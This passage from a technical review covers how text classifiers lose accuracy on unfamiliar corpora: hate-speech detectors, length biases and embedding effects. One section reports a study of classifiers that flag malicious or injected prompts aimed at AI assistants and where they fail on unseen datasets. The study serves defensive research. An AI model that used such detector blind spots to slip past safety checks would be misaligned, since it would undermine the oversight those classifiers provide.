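
Girón and colleagues point to Stormfront's narrower subject matter and older style. A classifier trained on comments from three platforms learns from many kinds of hostility, while one trained on a single forum can succeed by learning that forum's vocabulary. Measuring Hate Speech is also several times larger, which may matter as much. But the corpora alone do not determine the asymmetry, since RoBERTa, trained in the same way, scored 0.771 in one direction and 0.765 in the other. The tables give only one score for each model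 and direction, and retraining with another seed can greatly change behaviour on unfamiliar texts, so part of the difference between BERT and RoBERTa may be due to chance.

Transfer can also fail badly in both directions. In *ToxSyn-PT*, Brito, Dollis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Portuguese BERT on each of four corpora. Three of them, ToLD-BR, HateBR and OLID-BR, contain social-media posts. The fourth, ToxSyn-PT, contains sentences written by a language model. About half of these are toxic, and nearly all mention one of nine minority groups. The researchers added a fifth test set, a machine translation of ToxiGen, which is an English collection of statements about minorities. The table gives each classifier's true-positive rate for toxic texts.

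| Trained on | ToLD-BR | HateBR | OLID-BR | ToxiGen, translated | ToxSyn-PT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToLD-BR | **0.78** | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| HateBR | 0.78 | **0.89** | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| OLID-BR | 0.95 | 0.91 | **0.94** | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| ToxSyn-PT | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.77 | **0.94** |

The classifier trained on ToLD-BR found 10 of the 2,472 toxic texts in ToxSyn-PT. Its macro-F1 there was 0.35, barely above the roughly 0.34 that a classifier would score if it never flagged anything.

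The classifier trained on OLID-BR flagged too many comments in HateBR, although it had flagged far too few in another unfamiliar corpus. It found 91% of the toxic comments in HateBR, slightly more than the classifier trained on HateBR itself. But its macro-F1 was only 0.63, compared with 0.91 for the HateBR classifier, so it must have labelled many harmless comments as toxic.

Brito and colleagues conclude that detecting impulsive insults on social media and detecting structured prejudice against minorities are different tasks. That is plausible, and the success of the ToxSyn-PT classifier on ToxiGen supports it. However, language models also wrote most of the ToxiGen statements and translated all of those used here. The classifier may have transferred well because the two collections share a subject, a machine-written style, or both.

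### Detectors trained on several corpora

Existing detectors, including some trained on many datasets, also perform unevenly. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the F1 of four detectors on the same four benchmarks. F1 combines the share of hateful texts found with the share of flags that are correct.

| Benchmark | Llama Guard 3 | Cardiff-RoBERTa | LFTW-RoBERTa | Detoxify |
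|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 55.5 | 68.8 | 66.7 | **71.8** |
| Davidson | 75.8 | **90.8** | 82.3 | 73.6 |
| HateXplain | **79.9** | 71.7 | 72.4 | 63.5 |
| HateBenchSet | **85.3** | 82.7 | 79.4 | 75.4 |

Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, came first on two benchmarks and last on Measuring Hate Speech. Detoxify came first on Measuring Hate Speech and last on three other benchmarks. A ranking from any single benchmark would therefore have misled someone working with another. The F1 scores cannot all be compared directly across benchmarks, because F1 depends on the share of hateful texts. Measuring Hate Speech also grades severity on a continuous scale, so computing F1 on it requires choosing a cutoff for what counts as hateful.

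Adding source corpora helps most when their label definitions cover the target's. In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection*, Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) trained BERT on seven corpora and tested it on sixteen. On the Davidson corpus of tweets, apparently not among the seven, the model scored a macro-F1 of 49.4. After training on all sixteen, it scored 91.4. The researchers had merged tweets labelled "offensive" with those labelled "hate", which made 83% of the corpus positive, so a classifier that flagged every tweet would have scored about 45.

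Much of that gain was possible without the Davidson labels. When Dang and colleagues instead added about 46,000 web texts labelled by a large language model to the original seven corpora, the score on Davidson rose to 78.4. But the same addition lowered the score on Gahd, a German corpus, from 53.2 to 45.7.

### An attempt to split the loss

When a classifier performs worse on a corpus in another language, the cause could be the language or other differences between the corpora. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*. They trained a multilingual BERT on OLID, a corpus of English tweets, and tested it on MLMA, a hate-speech corpus with English, French and Arabic parts.

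Macro-F1 was 0.795 on OLID and 0.431 on the English part of MLMA. Because both datasets are in English, the paper called the whole difference of 0.364 the dataset effect. Subtracting the French score (0.366) and the Arabic score (0.254) from the English MLMA score gave language effects of 0.065 and 0.177. The paper concluded that the dataset, and especially its annotation standards, mattered far more than the language.

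The subtraction works only if the dataset effect is the same in all three languages. It may not be, because macro-F1 depends on class balance even when a classifier's true-positive and false-positive rates do not change. Ren and colleagues counted every MLMA text as offensive unless its sole label was "normal", which makes 88.2% of the English texts offensive, compared with 79.6% of the French and 72.7% of the Arabic. In OLID's official test set, the share is about 28%.

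The classifier found about 68% of the offensive texts in OLID. Combined with an assumed false-positive rate of 10%, this gives roughly its actual macro-F1 there. If both rates had stayed the same on MLMA, changes in class balance alone would have produced the scores in the second column.

| Part of MLMA | Macro-F1 if both rates had stayed the same | Observed macro-F1 | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
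| English | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Arabic | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

On these figures, class balance could account for about half of the 0.364 dataset effect. The extra loss on Arabic would grow from 0.18 to 0.29 and exceed the remaining dataset effect of 0.18. The true split is uncertain because the Arabic texts may also differ in subject or annotation, but the ranking of the two effects depends on the metric. The remaining dataset effect still combines differences in annotation rules, topics and collection method. The MLMA texts were found by searching for words connected with identity groups, which favours indirect prejudice over the plain profanity common in OLID.

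Further fine-tuning on just 500 target texts recovered some of the loss, raising macro-F1 to 0.608 on French and 0.684 on Arabic, but it also lowered performance on the source corpus. After adaptation to English MLMA texts, three runs scored 0.371, 0.686 and 0.248 on OLID, where the original classifier had scored 0.795. Training on both corpora together reduced the OLID score by only 0.03 to 0.04.

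### Whether instruction-tuned models transfer better

A fine-tuned encoder outputs class numbers without access to what the class names mean. An instruction-tuned language model receives a question along with the text, so it might apply a new corpus's definition without training on that corpus. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) converted 36 English hate-speech datasets into about 650,000 examples that pair a question with a text, and used them to train a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. They then trained nine more models, leaving out a different test dataset each time.

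The 17 test tasks include yes/no questions, classification into finer categories, and two writing or marking tasks. Most scores are macro-F1. The second row below gives the average score on the main yes/no question from each of five datasets, such as whether a text is hateful.

| Test | Prompting alone | Target dataset left out | Target dataset included |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 tasks | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 |
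| Main yes/no question, five datasets | 67.4 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
| HatEval, whether a tweet is hateful | 58.1 | 52.5 | 56.8 |
| HatEval, further questions about hateful tweets | 33.3 | 29.3 | 80.0 |

Training on other hate-speech datasets helped somewhat on a new target dataset, but less than half as much as the target's own training data did. On six of the 17 tasks, the model that had not seen the target dataset did worse than the same base model prompted without extra training.

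The loss depended strongly on the question. Leaving the target dataset out of training lowered scores by 13.9 points on average over all tasks, but by only 5.0 on the main yes/no questions. Both HatEval tasks use tweets from the same collection, yet leaving HatEval out lowered scores by 4 points on the first task and 51 on the second, which covers, among other things, whether the hatred is aimed at an individual. The labels are a more likely cause of the larger loss than unfamiliar tweets, which cannot be the main reason because the loss on the first task was so small. Edman and colleagues note that about half of HatEval's training examples for the second task's question about individuals count as targeted, compared with 85% and 88% in two other datasets with a similar question. They suggest that the annotation guidelines or collection methods differ.

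This experiment did not include an encoder trained on the same 36 datasets with one left out, so we cannot conclude from it that instruction tuning transfers better than ordinary fine-tuning. Girón and colleagues compared the models more directly by fine-tuning large models and encoders on identical corpora, and found that the large models usually kept more of their performance.

They also tried a method that learns less from the source. A language model answered ten fixed questions about each text, such as whether it targets a protected group or contains a slur, and a small decision tree learned how to combine the answers. With Mistral 24B and HateXplain as the source, this method scored 0.830 in-domain and averaged 0.901 on the other four test sets, compared with 0.924 and 0.658 for ordinary fine-tuning. With Measuring Hate Speech as the source, fine-tuning was slightly better on the other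 corpora as well, at 0.910 against 0.897. Limiting what a model can learn from its source thus raised scores on other corpora when the source transferred badly, but lowered them slightly when it transferred well.

### Malicious prompts: one dataset left out at a time

Developers of AI assistants use classifiers to detect prompts that try to misuse or hijack the assistant. Published classifiers often have an in-domain AUROC above 0.99. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested how much of that performance remains when a classifier is applied to a dataset left out of its training data.

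The study combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. Two were so similar that Fomin merged them for testing, leaving 17. The classifiers were linear probes rather than fine-tuned models. Fomin trained only a logistic regression on the internal vector that a language model computes at the end of the user's message, much like training a classification layer on a frozen encoder.

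Fomin first used five-fold cross-validation, which randomly splits the whole collection into five parts and uses each part to test a classifier trained on the other four. Every dataset therefore supplies both training and test prompts. Fomin then used a leave-one-corpus-out test, which uses each dataset in turn to test a classifier trained on the others.

| Language model supplying the vectors | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out |
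|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four models looked equally good in cross-validation, but their results on new datasets differed by up to 0.09. Official test splits did not predict performance on new datasets any better. Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.997 on such splits.

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so AUROC can't be calculated for them individually. Fomin therefore pooled the scores from all 17 tests to get an AUROC for left-out datasets. Those scores come from 17 different classifiers, and a 0.7 from one may not be equivalent to a 0.7 from another. Some of the fall in AUROC could reflect mismatched scales instead of poorer ranking within each dataset. Fomin also found that the best threshold varied widely between tests,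 which is consistent with this.

Measuring accuracy on each dataset separately avoids the pooling problem, though the result depends on the 0.5 threshold. Six datasets have official test splits, which allow a comparison between familiar and unfamiliar sources.

| Dataset | Accuracy, dataset included in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
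| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The loss ranges from 1 to 25 percentage points, and the in-domain score does not predict which datasets will lose the most. Mosscap had the highest accuracy when it was included in training but lost 20 points when it was left out. Enron consists of ordinary business emails, so its 82.6% accuracy means that the classifier flagged about one harmless email in six.

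Detection rates differed widely even between datasets with a similar purpose. The classifier caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 42.8% of those in HarmBench. The weak spots also changed with the language model. On InjecAgent, a dataset about assistants that use tools, the probe caught 98.9% of the malicious prompts with vectors from Llama-3.1-8B and none with vectors from Qwen-3.5-2B.

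### Recognising the dataset instead of the class

When a dataset contains only malicious prompts, any sign of where a prompt came from also predicts its label. A classifier could do well in cross-validation by learning that business emails are harmless and that a certain prompt format is malicious. These shortcuts no longer help when the classifier is applied to a new dataset.

To test whether signs of a prompt's source dataset were available, Fomin trained another classifier to identify that dataset. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, which converts a model's vectors into a much longer list of features, few of them active at once. With the raw vectors used for the 0.996 and 0.912 scores, accuracy was 89.1%, still very high for a choice among so many datasets.

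A prompt's dataset can be identified with high accuracy, so the malicious-prompt classifier could use the same cues. To look for evidence that it did, Fomin removed one dataset at a time from training and compared each feature's new weight with its weight in the full classifier. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if removing any one dataset leaves it with less than half its original weight. One feature that seemed to separate the classes well kept only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was removed. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 (28%) were shortcuts. In Gemma-3-27B the share was 44%. The 28% falls to 14% if the threshold is lowered from half the original weight to 30%, and rises to 56% if the threshold is raised to 70%.

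However, removing the 14 shortcut features changed AUROC by only 0.001. Other features evidently carried the same information, and Fomin does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap. Single-class datasets explain at most part of the gap, which still averaged 12.5 points across five datasets that each contain substantial numbers of both classes.

Seven standard remedies did little. They included:

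- adversarial training, which rewards the model for features that a second classifier cannot use to name the dataset;
- giving more weight to prompts from small datasets or balancing the types of attack;
- balancing the two classes;
- deleting the directions in the vectors that best identify the dataset;
- switching off the shortcut features, tested on Gemma.

The methods' average effects on left-out datasets ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. Fomin did not tune every method exhaustively, so further tuning might improve some of them.

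Deleting the directions that identify the dataset gave the worst average result, although accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another. Deleting the same number of random directions had almost no effect, so the dataset directions must also have carried information about malice. If most emails in the collection are harmless, for instance, the features that mark a text as an email will help to identify both its source and its class, and removing them will discard evidence about the class. Methods that rely on separating source from class will work poorly on such data.

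The probes leave the language model unchanged, so fine-tuning cannot have caused these losses by distorting its features. Fomin also tested two publicly available detectors fine-tuned from the same encoder, DeBERTa-v3-base. One flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts but missed every directly harmful request and 92% of the malicious instructions hidden in documents or other data. The other caught nearly all of these but also flagged 82.4% of the harmless prompts. The developers had built both detectors to find attempts to hijack an assistant, and this different definition may partly explain the missed harmful requests, but it does not explain why the second detector flagged so many harmless prompts.

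Leaving out a dataset is a stricter test than cross-validation, but the result still depends on which datasets are in the collection. If two datasets come from similar sources or use the same method, leaving out only one keeps similar data in training and understates the loss. When Fomin left out both datasets of harmful requests at once, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. If none of the datasets resembles the prompts users send, the average over them may be too high or too low.

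### Several differences in every drop

All these comparisons change the whole corpus at once. BERT's drop from 0.845 on Stormfront to 0.601 on Measuring Hate Speech could come from differences in writers, subjects, style, post length or annotators' instructions, or from any combination of these.

Adding more corpora does not necessarily isolate the effect of text length. Even if performance loss correlated perfectly with length across 17 datasets, the cause might be the kind of text that tends to be short. Emails, tool outputs and one-line requests also differ in format, subject and share of malicious prompts, and 17 results are too few to separate the effects of so many properties that vary together.

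The two HatEval tasks are unusual because they use nearly the same texts with different labels, so differences in performance between them are fairly clearly due to labelling. Measuring the effect of length or style would require texts that have the same labels and differ only in length or only in style. Transfer between long and short reviews on the same site comes closer to this than most comparisons do. A low score on the target corpus can also include cases where the classifier was right and the given label was wrong, which can be identified only by rereading the individual texts.

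## Controlled experiments on text length

Transformers classify very short texts well when fine-tuned on texts of the same kind. Karl and Scherp (2022), in *Transformers are Short-text Classifiers*, fine-tuned six transformer models, including BERT, on collections of short texts and compared them with models designed specifically for short texts. The transformers outperformed those models on almost every collection. The table gives BERT's accuracy on held-out texts from the collection it was fine-tuned on.

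| Collection | Average length in tokens | Classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, phrases about films | 20.3 | 2 | 91.4% |
| Search-engine snippets | 18.1 | 8 | 88.2% |
| TREC, questions sorted by type | 10.1 | 6 | 99.4% |
| NICE-2, goods or services | 3.8 | 2 | 99.7% |
| NICE-45, kinds of goods and services | 3.8 | 45 | 72.8% |

The last two rows use the same entries. From fewer than four tokens, the models could nearly always tell goods from services, but they often could not pick the right trade class out of 45. Training settings also mattered on the harder task, where changing them raised the score of another transformer, ERNIE 2.0, from about 46% to 68%. Karl and Scherp ran most of their experiments only once, but the scores are high enough to show that short length alone does not make these models fail. If a classifier trained on reviews fails on one-line comments, the more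 likely causes are a link between length and label in the source corpus, or a difference in length between the two corpora.

### When length predicts the label

Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, came across the first of these causes while classifying insurance claims. They wanted early warning of very costly claims, but the files on these claims differed in length from the files on ordinary ones, and their models learned to use the difference. They call this sequence length learning.

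To study the length imbalance on public data, they created it themselves. From a large corpus of Yelp reviews they kept only favourable reviews of up to 127 tokens and unfavourable reviews longer than that. They did the same with Amazon reviews, using a limit of 92 tokens. Each limit was the one that best separated the two classes in the unaltered corpus. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the altered corpora and tested it on the ordinary test reviews, on those that followed the training pattern (matched), and on those that broke it (reversed, meaning long favourable reviews and short unfavourable ones).

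| Training reviews | Ordinary test | Matched | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, unaltered | 97.6% | 98.0% | 97.1% |
| Yelp, altered | 56.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Amazon, unaltered | 94.7% | 95.1% | 94.1% |
| Amazon, altered | 53.4% | 100% | 0% |

After training on the altered Yelp reviews, RoBERTa labelled every short review favourable and every long one unfavourable, regardless of content. It would have scored perfectly on an in-domain test, because the altered corpus contains only matched reviews. The ordinary test set also contains reversed reviews, all of which RoBERTa got wrong, so its 56.0% accuracy is the share of matched reviews in that set.

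The result was much the same for pairs of sentences. On a question-and-answer task, accuracy was again 100% on matched pairs and 0% on reversed ones. On MNLI, which has three classes, accuracy was 100% on matched pairs and 13.3% on reversed ones, well below the 33% expected from guessing. RoBERTa-large, Electra and BigBird also scored 100% on matched Yelp reviews and close to zero on reversed ones. Baillargeon and Lamontagne trained each classifier only once, so small differences in their tables mean little, but chance can hardly explain a collapse that recurs across four datasets and four encoders.

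The imbalance is artificial, however, because in real corpora both classes usually contain some short and some long texts. Baillargeon and Lamontagne therefore repeated the experiment with partly overlapping lengths. To get a 50% overlap on Yelp, for example, they kept favourable reviews under 230 tokens and unfavourable reviews over 90 tokens. The unaltered corpora have overlaps of 88% (Yelp) and 92% (Amazon).

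| Overlap | Yelp: ordinary | Matched | Reversed | Amazon: ordinary | Matched | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98% | 98% | 97% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| 80% | 94% | 99% | 89% | 88% | 97% | 77% |
| 50% | 75% | 99% | 43% | 70% | 98% | 38% |
| 25% | 64% | 100% | 19% | 60% | 99% | 15% |
| 0% | 56% | 100% | 0% | 53% | 100% | 0% |

Even the mildest alteration lowered accuracy on reversed Amazon reviews by 17 percentage points, while accuracy on matched reviews rose by two points. A developer who saw only the matched score would have thought the classifier had improved.

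A natural corpus with 80% overlap might do less damage than these figures suggest. To reach that overlap in the Amazon data, Baillargeon and Lamontagne removed every unfavourable review of up to 40 tokens and every favourable one of 200 or more. Length then predicted the label perfectly for the shortest and longest training reviews. A natural corpus would probably keep a few short unfavourable reviews, which would push the classifier to rely partly on the words.

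### Where in the model the effect arises

To locate the effect, Baillargeon and Lamontagne trained one part of RoBERTa at a time on a fully separated corpus. Training only the encoder layers gave the same result as training everything, with 100% on matched texts and 0% on reversed ones. Training only the classification layer gave 98% and 51%. Training only the embeddings, the input vectors that represent tokens and their positions, gave 54% and 55%, so this model learned little about either length or content.

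They found the last result surprising because the position vectors number the tokens and could easily indicate how long a text is. But those vectors stayed in the model with their pretrained values while the encoder layers were trained, so the encoder layers may have learned to use length information that the vectors already supplied.

The score of 51% suggests that freezing the encoder gives partial protection. The frozen vectors contained enough information about content for the classification layer to get about half of the reversed texts right, but also enough about length to cause errors on the rest. Grunenwald and colleagues likewise found that classifiers on a frozen encoder still learned planted shortcuts.

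### Removing the cue

Baillargeon and Lamontagne got the best results from the simplest remedy, which was to delete every training review whose length fell outside the range shared by both classes and retrain RoBERTa on the rest.

| Corpus and overlap before the remedy | No remedy | Reviews outside the shared range deleted | Rewritten reviews added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 80% | 94.4% | 98.1% | 86.6% |
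| Yelp, 50% | 74.6% | 97.8% | 73.9% |
| Yelp, 25% | 64.5% | 97.5% | 79.1% |
| Amazon, 80% | 87.7% | 95.4% | 90.4% |
| Amazon, 50% | 70.3% | 95.2% | 77.2% |
| Amazon, 25% | 60.0% | 94.7% | 69.2% |

All scores are for the ordinary test set. The last column shows a remedy that keeps all the reviews and adds altered copies. To make the copies, a language model inserted words into short reviews and replaced pairs of words in long ones with single words, which brought the lengths of the two classes closer together. This usually raised accuracy, but far less than deletion did, and on Yelp it lowered accuracy at the two higher overlaps. When the classes share no lengths, deletion would leave no reviews, but adding altered copies still raised accuracy from 56.0% to 69.0% on Yelp and from 53.2% to 62.8% on Amazon.

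The deletion results also bear on the other possible cause, a difference in length between training and test texts. In the Amazon row with 25% overlap, the remaining training reviews had between about 70 and 85 tokens. The classifier still scored 94.7% on a test set with reviews of every length, the same as after training on the unaltered corpus. On Yelp, training on reviews of about 100 to 150 tokens gave 97.5%, against 97.6% for the unaltered corpus. Unfamiliar lengths did almost no harm overall once length no longer predicted the label. The classifiers could still have done worse on the very shortest reviews, for which Baillargeon and Lamontagne do not report separate scores. Their corpora were also so large that deletion left plenty of training examples, which might not be true of a corpus of a few thousand texts.

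### A natural imbalance

Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, describes a corpus in which such an imbalance occurs naturally. Ax-to-Grind contains about 10,000 Urdu news items, half of them fake. The genuine items are mostly brief dispatches and average 35 words, while the fake ones average 117. Haroon fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on this corpus and reached 92.9% accuracy in-domain. On Notri-Fact, a balanced Urdu corpus in which both classes average 160 to 170 words, the classifier labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles fake. When the model was trained on Notri-Fact and tested on Ax-to-Grind, its accuracy was 77.3%.

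A classifier that equates long with fake would behave this way, since a typical Notri-Fact article is longer than the average fake item in Ax-to-Grind. But the experiment does not isolate length. When Haroon cut every Ax-to-Grind item to 50 words before training and testing, in-domain accuracy fell only to 92.2%, so the classifier could do nearly as well with much less information about length. Haroon did not run that classifier on Notri-Fact, which would have been a more direct test.

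Another of Haroon's results shows that a classifier can put nearly all texts into one class for reasons other than length. A classifier trained on WELFake, a corpus of English news, did this with articles from a second English corpus. It received only the first 256 tokens of each article, and WELFake articles average 1,127 tokens, so many texts of both classes were the same length after truncation. Differences between publishers are a more plausible cause than length in this case, and they may have contributed to the Urdu result too.

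### Transfer between short and long reviews

In *Text Length Adaptation in Sentiment Classification*, Amplayo, Lim and Hwang kept the classes the same and changed the text length for the whole corpus. They trained one classifier on reviews of the target length and another on reviews of the other length, then tested both on the same target reviews. They call the difference between the two error rates the transfer loss, which is the same measure as the target drop. The table gives BERT's transfer loss in percentage points.

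| Reviews | Average words, short and long | Trained on long, tested on short | Trained on short, tested on long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, English | 22 and 372 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Restaurants, English | 22 and 249 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Films, Korean | 12 and 57 | 3.0 | 10.0 |

The restaurant reviews isolate length best, because both sets come from Yelp and the short ones are reviews of under 140 characters. The Korean reviews come from the two channels of Naver Movies. The English film reviews differ in more than length, since the short texts are sentences that researchers picked by hand from one website and the long ones are complete reviews from another. Each test set has only 400 reviews, so the smallest loss, 3.0 points, amounts to 12 reviews and could be partly due to chance.

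These losses are moderate. They are much smaller than the collapse on reversed reviews, but larger than the near-zero losses that Baillargeon and Lamontagne found after deleting reviews. One likely reason they are larger is that each classifier was trained on only 1,600 reviews. Another is that the test sets consisted entirely of texts of the unfamiliar length, whereas Baillargeon and Lamontagne's also contained many texts close to the training lengths.

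In all three pairs, performance dropped more when classifiers trained on short texts were tested on long ones than in the reverse direction. Amplayo and colleagues suggest that long reviews often praise one aspect of a restaurant and criticise another, a mix that a classifier trained on single remarks has not seen. For the opposite direction, they argue that a word such as "good" may signal strong approval in a short text and much weaker approval in a long one. This is plausible, because "good" may be the only opinion in a six-word comment but is one of dozens in a long review. A classifier trained on long reviews might then give the word too little weight to determine a comment's label. Amplayo and colleagues did not measure the weight of individual words, however.

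They also combined a change of length with a change of subject, using a convolutional network, an older kind of model that looks for short sequences of words. It classified short restaurant reviews equally well after training on long restaurant reviews (75.0% correct) and long film reviews (75.5%). On short film reviews, changing the subject lowered accuracy by about 11 points, from 72.8% after training on long film reviews to 62.0% after training on long restaurant reviews.

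Amplayo and colleagues' system, LeTraNets, creates training texts of the missing length by cutting long reviews into segments or joining short ones together, then trains two linked convolutional networks on the results. On restaurant reviews, it raised accuracy from 75.0% to 86.3% for long-to-short transfer and from 78.0% to 85.8% for short-to-long. Some of the artificial short texts, such as "Yet it is salty", make little sense as reviews by themselves. The method was not combined with BERT in these tests, so it is unclear how much it would add to a pretrained encoder.

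### Length biases learned from a prompt

A large language model can learn to link text length to a class from a few labelled examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, tested five models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters on seven two-class datasets. They usually put 16 examples in the prompt, taking the shortest available texts from one class and the longest from the other. They sorted the test texts into six groups by length and measured accuracy for each class in each group.

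Accuracy fell on texts whose length did not match the examples of their class, such as long texts from a class whose examples were short. The effect generally appeared at about eight examples and grew as Schoch and Ji added more, up to 32. On HANS, a difference of about three tokens between the classes' average lengths was enough to produce the effect, but the template sentences in HANS vary little in length, so three tokens is more noticeable there than it would be among film reviews. In one model family, ranging from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, larger models were not consistently more or less susceptible.

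Examples in a prompt can also undo a length bias. Schoch and Ji gave Llama 3 8B a length bias by fine-tuning it on 200 examples with the same kind of imbalance. Putting sixteen randomly chosen examples in the prompt largely removed the bias, but sixteen with the opposite imbalance overcorrected it, biasing the model towards the new pattern.

Choosing examples at random works only if text length is balanced across the labels in the collection. Examples drawn at random from Ax-to-Grind would still tend to pair long texts with "fake". Schoch and Ji expect their results to hold for larger models but did not test any, and today's leading models are far more capable than the ones they used.

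### How length changes a text's vector

These experiments show how text length affects classifiers' behavior, but not how it changes the vector that the classification layer receives. Most research on that question uses embedding models, which turn each text into a single vector so that texts can be compared by the angle between their vectors. *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in Transformer-based Models* (2024) reports that such models perform worse on longer texts because their vectors crowd into a narrow region. The vectors of short and long texts therefore have different distributions.

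The proposed cause is attention, the step in which each token's vector takes in information from the others. Attention replaces each vector with a weighted average, which preserves what the tokens have in common and weakens what distinguishes them. Engineers call this low-pass filtering. According to the paper, it becomes stronger as the text gets longer.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, accept that the vectors crowd together but dispute the cause. They argue that the main reason is the variety of meanings in a long text. Suppose a text's vector is the average of the vectors of its k sentences, each of length 1, and let D be the average distance between two different sentences, where distance means 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. The average distance between the text's vector and its sentences is then

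1 − √(1 − D·(k − 1)/k)

Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, and the expression under the root is the squared length of their average. That length also equals the average cosine between the text's vector and its sentence vectors, so subtracting it from 1 gives the distance.

In this model, length has no effect if all the sentences mean the same thing, because D is 0 and so is the result. If D is 0.5, the result is 0.13 for two sentences, 0.26 for ten and 0.29 for a hundred, so most of the effect of length comes within the first ten sentences. That is roughly the range between a one-line comment and an ordinary review, so length may still matter for transfer between the two.

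Real encoders do more than average sentences, so Gao and colleagues also ran an experiment. They lengthened sentences from scientific abstracts by repeating each one, adding the sentences that followed it, or adding random sentences from the whole collection. Repetition brought the vectors only slightly closer. Adding the following sentences had a larger effect, and with ten random sentences per text, the average distance between vectors fell about three times as much as with tenfold repetition.

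They then checked how well a search still worked. Almost every query sentence kept the same nearest neighbour after repetition, but at most about 70% did after other sentences were added.

The experiment separates length from variety of meaning, but it does not fully settle the dispute. Attaching nine other sentences to a sentence changes its meaning, so its neighbours should change somewhat even with a perfect embedding model. Neighbouring texts in the sequential version also share up to nine of their ten sentences, and this overlap itself brings their vectors closer together. Natural long texts rarely repeat one sentence ten times, so length and variety usually increase together. For a classifier trained on reviews and applied to comments, both accounts imply that the short texts' vectors will be more spread out than those of the training texts. Neither study tested whether this causes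 errors in fine-tuned classifiers, whose training also changes the vectors.

Text length can affect embedding vectors enough to mislead research on other subjects. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) examines the use of vector similarity to judge whether online comments have become more alike. On one Reddit forum, the average comment by right-leaning users shrank from 94 to 67 words within a few years. With the DeBERTa encoder, a simulation that changed only comment length reproduced 78% of the apparent difference between groups of users. The strength of the effect depends on the model. The correlation between simulated and observed similarity over time was 0.97 for DeBERTa and 0.95 for BGE, but 0.67 for mpnet.

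### Checking a source corpus

Baillargeon and Lamontagne think that most public datasets are free of sequence length learning, and their results for unaltered Yelp and Amazon reviews support this. But some widely used corpora contain length cues. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding shortcuts, reports that sentence pairs in MNLI tend to be labeled "neutral" when the second sentence is more than 1.5 times as long as the first.

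A developer can check for such cues before training by classifying the texts by length alone. This baseline needs only the labels and the token counts, which should come from the classifier's own tokenizer and be capped at its input limit. The developer finds the length cutoff that best separates the classes in the training texts and applies it to held-out texts. If there are two equally common classes, accuracy near 50% means that the cutoff predicts the class little better than chance. A single cutoff would miss some patterns, such as both very short and very long reviews being unfavourable, so it is safer to divide the texts into length bands and predict the more common class in each.

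The overlap between the classes is calculated from the same bands. Each band adds its share of the favourable texts or its share of the unfavourable texts, whichever is smaller. If the classes are equally common, the best accuracy possible from the bands alone is 1 minus half the overlap. An overlap of 88% gives an accuracy of 56%, which agrees with the Yelp result above. The example below uses an invented corpus of 1,000 film reviews.

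| Length | Favourable | Unfavourable | Share unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 words | 5 | 45 | 90% |
| 25 to 99 words | 95 | 105 | 53% |
| 100 to 299 words | 250 | 225 | 47% |
| 300 words or more | 150 | 125 | 45% |

Although the overlap is 90% and length alone classifies only 55% of the reviews correctly, nine out of ten of the shortest reviews are unfavourable. If the target corpus consists of one-line comments, all of them fall into that length band, and a classifier that has learned the pattern will tend to label them unfavourable. The developer should therefore check the balance of favourable and unfavourable reviews in the length bands where the target texts lie, as well as the overall figures.

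A classifier trained on a corpus with a length imbalance does not necessarily use that imbalance. Baillargeon and Lamontagne checked for this by comparing a classifier's accuracy on held-out texts that follow the length pattern with its accuracy on those that break it. The gap was 0.9 points for the unaltered Yelp corpus. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) uses a related check for a detector of AI-written text, training and testing separately within each length band.

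Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, apply a graphical method to common words such as "and" and "the" that would also suit length. A researcher would sort the texts from shortest to longest and plot the share of all favourable texts found among the shortest 10%, 20% and so on. If length and label are unrelated, the plot is a straight diagonal line. A second curve would use the classifier's decisions in place of the true labels. If it bends further from the diagonal than the first, the decisions depend on length more than the labels do. The second curve can also be drawn for unlabelled target texts, but a bend there is harder to interpret because length and opinion may be linked in the target corpus itself.

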